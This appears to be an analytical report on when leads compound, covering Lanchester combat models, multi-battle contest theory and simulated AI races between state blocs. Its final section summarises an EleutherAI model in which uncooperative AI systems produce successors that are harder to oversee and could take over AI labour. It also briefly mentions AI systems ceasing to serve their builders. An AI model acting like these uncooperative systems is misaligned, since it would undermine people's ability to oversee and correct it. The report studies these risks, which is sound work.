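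Under their test, a balance is stable if the product of the rates at which the two sides' own surpluses shrink exceeds the product of the rates at which each side's surplus harms the other. With only aimed fire and constant arrivals, the first product is zero, so the balance is always unstable. With ceilings, the test becomes Bellany's pq > ab. A similar comparison determines whether leads grow in some economic models of AI races.

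Under area fire with equal arrivals, a gap between the armies neither grows nor shrinks. Suppose two armies of 500 would again lose 5 soldiers a day each. If they start at 520 and 500 instead, the gap stays at 20 and the armies settle at about 510 and 490. If Blue receives one extra soldier a day, the gap grows by one soldier a day without compounding.

The third pattern shows that a stable balance doesn't protect a side from every attack. In the version of Bellany's model with ceilings of 750, Blue could destroy 500 Red soldiers before the numbers settled, but it would have to start with about 3,100 of its own. That is roughly four times the number it could sustain, so only a surge prepared in advance would work.

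Wozencraft and Moose also split each side into two forces, such as tanks and infantry. They never found more than two balance points in this version either, though they could not prove that more are impossible.

### When one side cannot see the other

Numbers help less when soldiers don't know where to shoot. In a model that Deitchman published in 1962, guerrillas lie in ambush and can aim at regular soldiers, while the regulars can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. Let G be the number of guerrillas and N the number of regulars:

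dG/dt = −cNG

dN/dt = −eG

The guerrillas win if 2eG is greater than cN² at the start. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* works through a case with 10 guerrillas, 100 regulars and e a thousand times c. The regulars fire without aiming, so each one's kill rate is c times the number of guerrillas, or 10c at the start. Each guerrilla is therefore 100 times as effective as each regular at first. If that advantage stayed fixed, as it does under the square law, both sides would be wiped out. In Deitchman's model the guerrillas win with 5 left, because they become harder to hit as their number falls.

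The regulars' strength still grows with the square of their numbers, however, and 142 of them would beat the same 10 guerrillas (own arithmetic). Poor information greatly increases the number of regulars needed to win, but a fight to the death still ends with one side wiped out.

*Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys* (Gaver and Jacobs, 1997) models an intervening force that faces fighters mixed with civilians. The soldiers take time to check whom they are aiming at, and the first side to lose 15% of its strength loses the battle. If the soldiers always tell fighters from civilians, a force of 120 loses to 100 fighters among 50 civilians, but a force of 130 wins. If they recognise only 80% of the fighters, a force of 130 loses and a force of 140 wins.

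*When Lanchester met Richardson, the outcome was stalemate* (MacKay, 2015) models guerrilla wars in which the sides can also build up their forces. It combines Deitchman's and Lanchester's equations with Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, in which each side arms in response to the other. The typical long-term result was a stalemate rather than destruction.

In these models, a war tends to end in total victory for one side when nobody retreats and replacements don't increase enough as losses mount. A lead of 20 soldiers can decide which side wins, although luck would make such a small lead less decisive in a real war. The exception is a war between two equally good armies that both fire blindly and receive equal reinforcements, which settles into a standoff. Resupply that responds fast enough to losses, as in Bellany's model, produces a lasting stalemate between sides of similar capacity.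 Reinforcements that arrive at a fixed rate, however high, don't produce one if even one side can aim.

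## Sequential contests in which rivals choose how hard to fight

Real rivals can hold back, unlike the armies in the attrition equations, which keep firing until one of them is gone. A rival that has fallen behind may decide that the next battle isn't worth fighting, and the leader then wins it with little effort. A lead can therefore grow even when neither side captures anything and the two remain equally strong.

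Economists first studied such contests in races between firms for a patent. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled two kinds of contest made up of successive battles. In a race, the first side to win a fixed number of battles takes the prize, as with sets in a tennis match. In a tug-of-war, a side must lead by a fixed number of wins, so each loss cancels an earlier win. In the tug-of-war, their main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. The same holds in the race under certain conditions.

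The trailing side's drop in effort is called the discouragement effect. In the survey *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad (2010) also finds it in knockout tournaments and in repeated fights for a throne or an office.

### A best-of-three contest

*Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect* (Klumpp and Polborn, 2005) gives the simplest example. Two equally able sides compete for a prize worth 1, which goes to the first to win two battles. Effort is in the same units as the prize, and neither side gets its effort back. Each battle follows the ratio formula with m = 1, so a side that exerts effort x against its rival's y wins with probability x / (x + y). Solving the game means starting with the last battle and working backwards.

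If each side has won once, the third battle decides the contest. A side that spends x against a rival's y can expect x / (x + y) − x from it. Spending more raises this expected payoff as long as y / (x + y)² is greater than 1, so both sides stop at x = y = 1/4. Each then wins half the time, so a tied contest is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each side.

In the second battle, the leader gets 1 if it wins and a tied contest, worth 0.25, if it loses, so the battle is worth 0.75 to it. The trailer gets the tied contest if it wins and nothing if it loses, so the battle is worth only 0.25 to it. At m = 1, rivals spend in proportion to what a battle is worth to them, so the leader spends 9/64 and the trailer 3/64. The leader wins the battle 75% of the time and the contest 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5% of the time. If every battle were a coin toss, the winner of the first would win the contest 75% of the time.

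The extra 12.5 points come entirely from the effort of fighting the third battle. If a coin toss settled a tie instead, a tie would be worth 1/2 to each side. Winning the second battle would then gain each side 1/2, so they would fight it on equal terms. With a third battle, the trailer wins the contest one time in eight, but its effort uses up nearly all of its expected winnings and leaves it with 1/64.

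Both sides know this before they start, so they fight hard over the first battle, which accounts for about half of their total expected spending.

The first battle matters less in a longer series if every battle is a coin toss, but its importance hardly falls with length when the sides choose how hard to fight. The table gives the first winner's chance of winning the whole contest (I calculated the coin-toss row myself).

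| | Best of 3 | Best of 9 | Best of 99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every battle a coin toss | 75% | 64% | 54% |
| Chosen effort, m = 0.5 | 78% | 73% | 75% |
| Chosen effort, m = 1 | 87.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

In the best-of-99 contest at m = 1, 56% of total spending goes to the first battle. A side that loses the first three battles of a long series spends about 1/5,000 as much on the fourth as its opponent does.

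The row for m = 0.5 differs from the earlier results on divided resources, where a lead shrank whenever m was below 1. Here the feedback depends on what each side hopes to gain, and a low m weakens it without reversing it.

At the other extreme, where the side that spends more on a battle always wins it, Konrad shows that the side that loses the first battle gives up, and its rival takes the prize unopposed. Winning the second battle would only tie the contest, and in a tied contest the rivals together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. A tie is therefore worth nothing to the side that is behind, so it has no reason to fight for one.

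Differences in ability also matter more in a long series. Klumpp and Polborn find that a side whose effort is more effective than its rival's is almost sure to win if there are enough battles. An early win or greater ability can therefore make one side a heavy favorite. Neither makes recovery impossible, because the trailing side could still win by fighting hard. It gives up only because it expects winning to take more effort than the prize is worth, and it may resume fighting if the prize becomes more valuable or outside help reduces the effort required.

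Klumpp and Polborn built their model to explain American presidential primaries, in which states vote one after another. In 1980, George Bush and Ronald Reagan each put about three-quarters of their campaign budgets into states that voted before the end of March, although those states had fewer than a fifth of the delegates. This pattern fits the model, but it also fits the older idea that voters like to back a winner. Vanderbilt University's *The momentum myth* (2019) describes a study of the 2016 primaries that looked for voters moving towards earlier winners and did not find them. The study tests the older idea more directly than it tests the model, which concerns what candidates spend.

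### When winning also brings an advantage

The first winner in the best-of-three contest gains only a better score. *Motivating over Time* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2012) adds a material benefit. Two rivals compete twice, each time for a separate prize of 1. The winner of the first contest has a cost of effort in the second that is a fraction a of the normal cost, and wins it with probability 1 / (1 + a). If the cost is halved, that probability is 67%.

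Rivals spend more on the first contest when they expect winning it to bring an advantage in the second. When a is 0.5, each spends 1/3 on it, compared with 1/4 if winning brought no advantage. This extra spending lowers each rival's expected payoff from the two contests together from 0.5 to 0.44.

Clark and colleagues also find that a larger reward for winning makes a side that starts out slightly weaker try harder, because an early win might put it ahead. If the side starts out much weaker, the larger reward discourages it further.

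A material advantage and discouragement reinforce each other. Suppose that in the second battle of the best-of-three contest, each unit of effort also costs the winner of the first battle half as much as it costs the trailer. The leader then exerts six times the trailer's effort instead of three times. It wins that battle 86% of the time and the contest 93% (own arithmetic).

In other conflicts, the loser can try to take back what it lost. Bang and Kim's *Conflict in the Shadow of Conflict* models a fight over a prize such as a newly found diamond mine. One side wins the mine in the first battle, and the other can then attack to seize it. θ measures how effective weapons are in attack compared with defence. In the simplest version, both sides arm equally for the second battle, and the holder keeps the mine with probability 1 / (1 + θ).

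The easier a gain is to defend, the harder both sides fight over it at the start and the less they fight afterwards. All the fighting happens in the first battle if the holder is perfectly secure (θ = 0), and in the second if attack and defence are equally effective (θ = 1). In both cases, each side's total effort is worth a quarter of the prize. Effort peaks in between, at about 31% of the prize per side, when θ is 1/3 and the holder keeps the mine 75% of the time (own arithmetic from the model's formulas). If attack is more effective than defence, nobody wants to hold the mine first, and the first battle doesn't take place.

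When the two sides are likely to keep any early gains, both have reason to commit their resources at the start. They may have used most of them before an observer can see who is ahead.

### How long an early win matters

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, prove that the trailing side in a tug-of-war does not keep fighting, even when the finish is still far away. Their proof covers the ratio formula with m no higher than 1 and a wider family of formulas.

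Each further win makes the next battle more valuable to the leader relative to its value to the trailer. As the lead grows, the leader's chance of winning the whole contest approaches certainty, no matter how large a margin the rules require. The table shows how quickly this happens at m = 1 when winning requires a 100-win lead (own arithmetic from their equations).

| Current lead | Leader's chance in the next battle | Leader's chance in the contest | Chance in the contest if every battle were a coin toss |
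| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 win | 81% | 90.5% | 50.5% |
| 2 wins | 98% | 99.8% | 51% |
| 3 wins | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 51.5% |

A side that leads by two still needs 98 more wins than its opponent, but the contest is practically over, because the trailing side would have to put great effort into two battles just to draw level, and would then have to start the contest again with a fight that takes just as much effort.

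Deng and colleagues trace this to exchangeability, which means that only the number of wins on each side matters, not their order. Races and tugs-of-war both have this property. An early win therefore never loses its effect, which Deng and colleagues call a long memory. After fifty more battles, the side that won the first still has one more win than it otherwise would have.

The paper then changes the rules so that a side has to win K battles in a row, which means one loss wipes out the leader's entire streak. A longer streak still gives the leader more reason to fight than the trailer has, but when K is large the trailer doesn't give up, because a single win would put it in front. For any given streak, the leader's chance of final victory approaches 50% as K increases.

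Random resets can also keep a lead from becoming permanent, but only if they tend to come before the leader can finish. Suppose a tug-of-war has some chance of returning to its starting position after each battle. If the lead needed to win is large enough, both sides will almost certainly have spells in which they are far behind, and neither side's lead will last. With a 10% chance of a reset after each battle, even a side that won every battle would have less than a 1% chance of getting 50 wins ahead without interruption, but an 81% chance of getting three ahead (own arithmetic).

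Contests in which the lead can be reversed take a lot of effort. Deng and colleagues prove that two rivals together expend effort equal to almost the full value of the prize if, and only if, each is almost certain to pass through a position that is worth very little to it. They call this condition transient dominance. In an ordinary tug-of-war, both rivals expend less effort because the one who is behind gives up.

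Deng and colleagues apply the idea to markets that new technology reopens from time to time. An incumbent firm defends its position with a large advantage, but only the firm that holds the position after the last round gets the prize. With enough rounds, the incumbent is almost certain to be overthrown at some point. They cite Nokia in mobile phones, Kodak in film and Blockbuster in video rental. These examples illustrate the mechanism but can't show how common it is, since all three firms are known for having fallen.

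An outsider can also remove the discouragement effect by helping whoever is behind. Barbieri and Serena (2022), in *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, find that the organiser of a best-of-three contest gets the most effort by favouring the loser of the first match in the second, just enough to give both players an equal chance of winning that match. At m = 1, this means giving that player's effort triple weight (own arithmetic). A foreign power that armed the losing side in a war could restore even odds in the same way.

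### When defeat is worse than missing the prize

In these models, a side that gives up loses only the prize, but defeat in a war can also mean prison or death. *From Custer to Thermopylae* (Gelder, 2014) models a race with a penalty for losing, and assumes that both sides care more about what happens soon than what happens later. The side that is behind then makes a last stand instead of giving up. Neck-and-neck races are common when the penalty is large relative to the prize, and landslides occur when the prize is relatively large.

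A penalty that both sides face does not have this effect unless the trailing side also has something to gain from delay. If the loser of the best-of-three contest suffers a penalty of 5, the difference between winning and losing rises from 1 to 6 for each side. Both spend six times as much, and the leader still wins the second battle 75% of the time.

By drawing level, the trailer may gain a chance of rescue. Suppose that after a tie there is a 50% chance that a ceasefire ends the war before the third battle, with no prize or penalty for anyone. If the third battle happens, each side spends 1.5 on it and has an expected result of −3.5, so a tie is worth −1.75. Winning the second battle improves the leader's result by 2.75, from −1.75 to 1, and the trailer's by 3.25, from −5 to −1.75. The trailer therefore fights harder than the leader and wins the second battle 54% of the time. With the same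 chance of a ceasefire but no penalty for losing the war, it would win that battle only 12.5% of the time (own arithmetic).

Konrad describes a related result for a tug-of-war in which the side that puts in more effort wins each battle. If losing the whole contest would hurt a side more than winning it would help, a side one step from losing fights harder than its opponent. The opponent then gains nothing by pushing that far, and both may stop fighting near the middle, which Konrad calls "eternal peace".

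Often only one side's survival is at risk, which can offset the discouragement of an early loss for that side even if it has no hope of rescue. Suppose victory is worth 3 to the defenders, who would otherwise die, and 1 to the attackers, who could go home. If the attackers win the first battle of a best-of-three war at m = 1, the defenders still have a 64% chance of winning the second and, if they do, a 75% chance of winning the third. Their chance of winning the war is therefore about 48% (own arithmetic).

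A side that is fighting for its life also has little reason to save resources. *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War* (Klumpp, 2021) gives each side a fixed budget that has no value after the contest, just as mortar shells have no civilian use. Klumpp finds an equilibrium in which both sides always commit the same fraction of what they have left, so the odds of each battle stay the same whoever is ahead. His result covers exponents up to 1/2, and he describes earlier work that also found constant odds in races with fixed budgets. In a best-of-three race between sides with equal budgets, the side that wins the first battle wins the race 75% of the time, as it would if each battle were a coin toss.

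When the odds of each battle are fixed, as in the gambler's ruin problem, luck averages out, so budget size still matters a great deal. At m = 0.5, a side with 60 units against 40 wins about 55% of battles, but it wins about 88% of the time in a tug-of-war where victory requires a lead of 10 battles (own arithmetic).

A united group that faces destruction is more like these last cases than like a candidate in a primary. It has more to lose than a prize, its unused weapons will be worthless after defeat, and it may gain from holding out until help arrives. The laboratory evidence is less clear-cut. In *Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests*, Gelder and Kovenock (2015) found that most players escalated, although the size of the penalty affected how often they made last stands or surrendered.

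The comparison fails when individual fighters can save themselves. The Iraqi soldiers who fled near Fallujah in 2014 could leave the battle even though the state they served could not. An attacker who spares anyone who surrenders lowers the penalty for losing, so defenders can again become discouraged, which a threat to kill everyone would prevent. Determination also can't replace the weapons or territory that a side loses to its opponent with each defeat.

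## Simulated AI races between states and between kinds of AI system

When two states compete over AI, a lead can compound even without fighting. The state with better AI earns more from it and can spend the extra income on improving it. The follower's main protection is diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to its rivals through trade, publication, imitation or theft.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, models a contest between a leading and a following bloc of countries. Both use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. The paper defines a bloc as having a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback widens its lead faster than the rival can close it.

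### Three gaps that feed one another

The model has three gaps between the leading bloc and the follower: how good their AI is (technology, x), how widely their economies use it (deployment, z), and how many chips, data centres and how much electricity they have to run it (hardware, h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 is parity, and each additional 0.69 doubles the ratio, so 1.6 is a fivefold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold one.

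During a head start, each gap also grows for outside reasons. After that, the gaps depend only on one another:

x' = (λx × x) + (β × z)

z' = (ρ × x) + (λz × z) − τ × (z − h)

h' = (λh × h) + (μ × y)

- β is how much the experience of running AI at scale improves the technology.
- ρ is how much better technology increases deployment.
- μ is how much of an income gap (y) turns into extra hardware.
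- λx, λz and λh are what each gap does by itself. A negative value means that diffusion or the follower's investment shrinks it.
- τ holds deployment back when it outruns hardware, and applies only when z is larger than h.

When hardware is short, h also replaces z in the first equation, because only running systems produce experience. The income gap is x + z if investment responds quickly, or x + h if hardware is the limit.

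Suppose first that hardware is plentiful and that both λx and λz are negative, so each gap would fade by itself. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ / |λz|. To keep that technology gap from shrinking, the leader needs a deployment gap of only |λx| / β. If the first number is larger than the second, both gaps grow. That happens when

βρ > λxλz

This rule has the same form as Wozencraft and Moose's test for two armies. A lead can therefore compound even though technology diffuses, if the loop between learning and deployment is strong enough.

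Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented archetypes. In the "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The strength of the loop (βρ) is 0.81, compared with 0.04 for the forces that shrink the lead (λxλz), so the lead grows. In the "scaling wall", β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The loop's strength is then 0.005, compared with 0.0625 for the opposing forces, so the lead fades. The table also gives the rate at which the gap eventually changes in each case (this report's calculation from the equations, assuming investment responds quickly).

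| Archetype | βρ | λxλz | Change in the gap with plentiful hardware | Change when hardware is the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | +70% a year | +15% a year |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | −18% a year | −22% a year |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | +13% a year | −2% a year |

With plentiful hardware, the flywheel's gap doubles every year. Because the gap is logarithmic, each doubling squares the leader's advantage, so a twofold advantage would become fourfold after one year and sixteenfold after two.

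A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel considerably but doesn't stop it, because the leader spends its extra income on more hardware. Under a shortage, a lead compounds if βμ > λx(λh + μ). For the flywheel, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02.

The "stable gap" archetype fails the first test for stability but passes the second. Only the hardware limit keeps its lead from growing, and the lead then takes about 32 years to halve. If the leader put slightly more of its income into hardware (μ of 0.07 instead of 0.05), the lead would compound (own arithmetic).

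### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma simulated 4,000 races, each covering 20 years, and drew most of the values at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The table shows the share of races in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
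| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In each group, 20% to 24% of the races converged, meaning that their leads tended to fade. A longer head start barely changed this share but left the blocs further apart after 20 years. Similarly, in the equation gap' = k × gap, a larger initial lead makes the later gap larger but doesn't affect whether the gap grows or shrinks.

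About 96% of the races that reached a hundredfold gap involved an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Sytsma puts a race in this class if λx is above zero, which means that a technology gap widens without help from deployment or hardware. The class includes races where the other loops also contributed, so the explosion could account for at most 96% of the hundredfold gaps.

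That leaves 82 races in which the leader got a hundred times ahead without an explosion. Reinvestment in hardware caused 80 of these leads and the flywheel alone caused two, since races that start with the flywheel usually run short of hardware. Sytsma's shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosive races took about three years.

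### Why the shares are not probabilities

These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λx, −0.30 to 0.50. Sytsma sampled this range uniformly, so about 62% of the draws were positive, and none of those races could converge. Because λz is always negative, a positive λx makes λxλz negative, and βρ always exceeds it.

About 78% of the races with self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the others. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance but accepted the rest of the model would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time, instead of about half the time (own arithmetic).

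The upper limit of 0.50 depends on several assumptions. It starts from an estimate that progress in AI software is currently equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and that automating AI research would make this progress about four times as fast. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after diffusion. If only a tenth remained, the upper limit would be about 0.21, and 41% of draws would be above zero (own arithmetic).

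The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research and that λx then stays constant for 20 years. If the follower automated its own research a year or two later, the technology gap might stop widening while AI kept improving quickly on both sides. An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, in which AI speeds up AI research, doesn't by itself imply that λx is positive.

Between 16% and 38% of races in each group diverged without reaching the hundredfold mark, and in these the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. The rule predicts the direction of a gap but not its size, so a lead can compound for two decades and remain small.

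Even a hundredfold gap would not give the leader everything, because the follower keeps its economy, just as the slower side in an urn model keeps its balls, and may be richer than it was at the start. The gap can grow without limit in the model because catch-up forces don't strengthen as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if they did, the gap would level off at a very large size.

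The model leaves out coercion, alliances and loss of control over AI. A leader might attack long before its income was a hundred times its rival's, several followers might pool their hardware, and AI systems might stop serving the bloc that built them. Sytsma takes no position on whether an economic advantage would turn into political or military dominance.

### Responding after the leader is far ahead

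In a second set of simulations, the follower did nothing until the leader's income was five times its own. Sytsma tested two responses on the races that had reached a hundredfold gap. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often the strongest version of each response kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20 and, when it failed, how long it delayed that gap on average.

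| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% prevented, 1.3 years' delay | 92.8% prevented, 6.9 years' delay |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% prevented, 0.1 years' delay | 19.3% prevented, 1.3 years' delay |

The flywheel archetype shows why denial works so well without an explosion. The strong version of denial reduces both β and μ by 30% and makes the technology and hardware gaps fade faster. When hardware is the limit, the gap then grows by about 0.6% a year instead of 15% (own arithmetic), so the lead survives but takes more than a century to double.

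With an explosion, the same policy lowers λx by 0.06. Positive values of λx in the sample average about 0.25, so most stay positive. The policy therefore does poorly because Sytsma limited how strong it could be, and one several times as strong would do better. Acting earlier also helps. Strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of explosive races if the follower started while the gap was still small.

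The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 races. It also depends on the assumption that a country with a fifth of its rival's income can restrict that rival's chips and supply chains. This might be possible if the follower or one of its allies made something the leader could not replace. Otherwise, the policy would weaken as the gap grew, and delay would be more dangerous than in the simulations.

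The RAND report's preface describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" once the feedback has taken hold, but its conclusion says that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent. The equations support the conclusion, because if a policy makes the growth rate negative, the gap shrinks however large it is. The deadline in the simulations comes from the 20-year horizon and the hundredfold mark, and the gap can still shrink after that deadline has passed.

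### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma's leader stays ahead through better technology, wider deployment or more hardware. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson considers whether size alone could keep a leader ahead. He starts from the fact that economies have recently grown at roughly constant rates. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, their shares of their combined output stay the same.

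AGI might change this because a country could use its output to make more workers, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output and so more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much, but he thinks there is good reason to expect that it will.

His formula for such growth is

Y(t) = Y(0) / (1 − k × Y(0) × t)

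where Y is output and k is a constant. It follows that the growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so a country with 50% more output grows 50% faster. Take two countries that don't trade or copy each other, with outputs of 60 and 40. If k is 0.0005, they start with growth rates of 3% and 2% (own arithmetic, as are the other figures for this pair).

| Year | Larger country's output and growth rate | Smaller country's output and growth rate | Larger country's share |
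| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60, at 3% | 40, at 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 150, at 7.5% | 67, at 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600, at 30% | 100, at 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000, at 300% | 118, at 5.9% | 98% |

The smaller country loses nothing and almost triples its output, but its share falls from 40% to 2%. This model is equivalent to the urn with an exponent of 2, but with no randomness. As in Oliveira's proof, the larger side's output would become infinite first, a few months after year 33, so real growth has to stop accelerating before then.

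The smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, about 17 years behind. Suppose growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, then stays at that pace. When the smaller country reaches that pace, the larger one is about 8.5 doublings ahead and produces more than 300 times as much. If the lag were two years instead of 17, the larger country would be only one doubling ahead. The final gap therefore depends on how many times output doubles during the lag.

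Davidson then adds trade, which changes who counts as the larger side. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stood alone while everyone else traded, the other three-quarters would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, and that the United States and its allies together already exceed it.

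Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs to sustain growth. Making advanced chips, for example, involves companies in several countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the total, and if output later doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw gradually, or get better terms by threatening to withdraw.

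He takes diffusion much more seriously as an obstacle. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can copy them. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, for example, the published results alone made similar systems much easier to build. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. American AI might tell German workers how to build new robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more there.

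Davidson concludes that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He is unsure how hard that would be, since companies would lose sales and the whole country would be poorer in the short run. He suggests it might happen if a small group seized power in the leading country with the aim of outgrowing everyone else, or if America and its allies extended their existing controls on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind.

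A bloc that outgrew the rest would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties who expect this have a reason to refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a single country, whose government could prevent part of it from breaking away, or a bloc with a strong common ideology.

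The lead also might not last, because technology may eventually reach its limits and followers could then catch up. Davidson thinks a leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it is still ahead, since nearly all of the sun's energy goes there. If the leader took 90% of those resources while it had 90% of world output, its share would not fall when followers copied its technology later. This step comes closer to a point of no return than any other in the argument, although he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

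Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to build more machinery than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. To pass that in nine months, a company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time nearer to one year just after AGI. In a later note he called the scenario more plausible, because the company might begin this phase with AI well beyond AGI, but he still thinks it is unlikely.

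### Whether copying speeds up too

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. Engineers who take apart a foreign product need months or years to understand it and make their own version. If AI speeds up the leader's progress a hundredfold, people elsewhere will still copy at the old pace, and what they copy will be obsolete by the time they finish, because six months at the leader's speed amounts to 50 years of ordinary progress.

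Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, because in a research programme run by AI systems, almost no one would know the important secrets and there would be no employees for a foreign government to recruit. He concludes that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson replied that followers would also have AI, either their own or bought from the leader. If AI made invention a hundred times as fast, he saw no reason for it to speed up copying by less, since copiers start with more clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if followers had AI of similar quality, but he didn't think they would have it in time.

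So they disagree mainly about what followers have during the fast period. In the earlier example, the question is whether the lag shrinks as growth speeds up. If output doubles once a year, a six-month lag puts the leader 1.4 times ahead. If output doubles every month and the lag stays at six months, the leader is six doublings, or 64 times, ahead. If copying speeds up along with growth, the lag might shrink to two weeks, and the leader would again be only 1.4 times ahead (own arithmetic).

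The outcome also depends on whether improvements in AI software slow down before robots and factories have transformed the economy. Davidson expects that they will, which would give followers years to obtain equally good AI. Kokotajlo expects rapid software progress to overlap with the industrial transformation, so that the leader already has more than half of the useful machinery by the time others catch up in software. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead might be enough if software advanced as quickly as in *AI 2027*. Neither can point to an economy that has grown this fast, and their estimates of how quickly machines could build more machines are guesses.

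Even a very large economic lead may not give a country control over others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea's. The United States can't dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that a lead on the scale he describes would probably bring the technology to neutralise those weapons. That may be so, but the growth equations don't include that assumption.

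### Cooperative and uncooperative AI systems

The AI systems that a country or company uses could also compete with each other. In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a model of the AI labour that builds new AI. In the model, cooperative labour tends to produce successors that help people oversee and correct them, while uncooperative labour tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee. The two kinds compete for a share of each new generation, as two species compete for space.

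The main rates in the model are:

- how well each kind reproduces itself in the next generation
- how often cooperative labour produces uncooperative systems by accident
- how much misbehaviour people and cooperative systems find, and how quickly they fix it
- how quickly new systems replace old ones.

In the central version, both kinds of AI system reproduce equally well, and uncooperative labour rises from 5% of the total before settling at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary.

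A much simpler calculation shows how the uncooperative share of labour can settle between the extremes. Suppose 5% of what cooperative labour builds turns out uncooperative by accident, and people then correct 13% of all uncooperative output. If the uncooperative share is 25%, accidents raise it to 28.75%, and corrections bring it back to 25%. The same steps take a share of 5% to 8.5% in the next generation, and a share of 60% to 54%. The share moves towards 25% from either side, so no threshold separates starting shares that lead to different outcomes.

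Without any correction, the uncooperative share would eventually reach 100%, even though uncooperative systems have no advantage in reproducing themselves, because accidents turn cooperative output into uncooperative output but hardly ever do the reverse. This steady conversion would be enough even if early victories didn't make later ones easier.

EleutherAI's full model contains positive feedback. People depend on AI to help them oversee AI, so a larger share of uncooperative systems weakens oversight, and more of them then survive into the next generation. In the central version, however, changing the initial share doesn't change the final share, so an early gain by uncooperative systems is less important than the rates that apply afterwards.

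Fairly small changes in those rates alter the result. The share stays below 10% if accidental production is half the central estimate, if uncooperative systems reproduce about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones, or if finding and fixing problems is three to six times more effective. Somewhat more pessimistic values lead to a complete takeover of AI labour. When EleutherAI sampled the uncertain rates, about 35% of the simulated futures ended well.

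The evidence for the rates is weak, and the central result is more pessimistic than current systems justify because the model assumes that all observed misbehaviour is the kind that passes itself on to successors. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were of this kind, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%.

The uncooperative labour in the model includes systems with many different faults, which need not share a goal or act as one side, so a 25% share would not mean that a quarter of AI systems had joined a power grab. The model also leaves out possible events in an open struggle, such as uncooperative systems attacking cooperative ones or developers moving resources from growth to safety. It is least reliable when the uncooperative share is large.

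In the simulations, there is no abrupt change when AI labour overtakes human labour in AI development, and no single handover after which control is lost or secure. Failure can still be quick. Among the simulated futures that ended with an uncooperative share above 20%, half had passed that level by about 1.4 years after AI matched human labour in AI development, when AI was doing about ten times as much of this work as people. The fastest quarter took five months or less, and the slowest quarter took more than three years.

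EleutherAI points out that the smoothness results partly from keeping the rates constant. In *AI 2027*, a new generation of AI is suddenly far less cooperative than the one before it, and a jump like this also causes abrupt failure in the model. A gradual change gives less warning than a sudden jump, which would tend to show up as a rise in observed misbehaviour.

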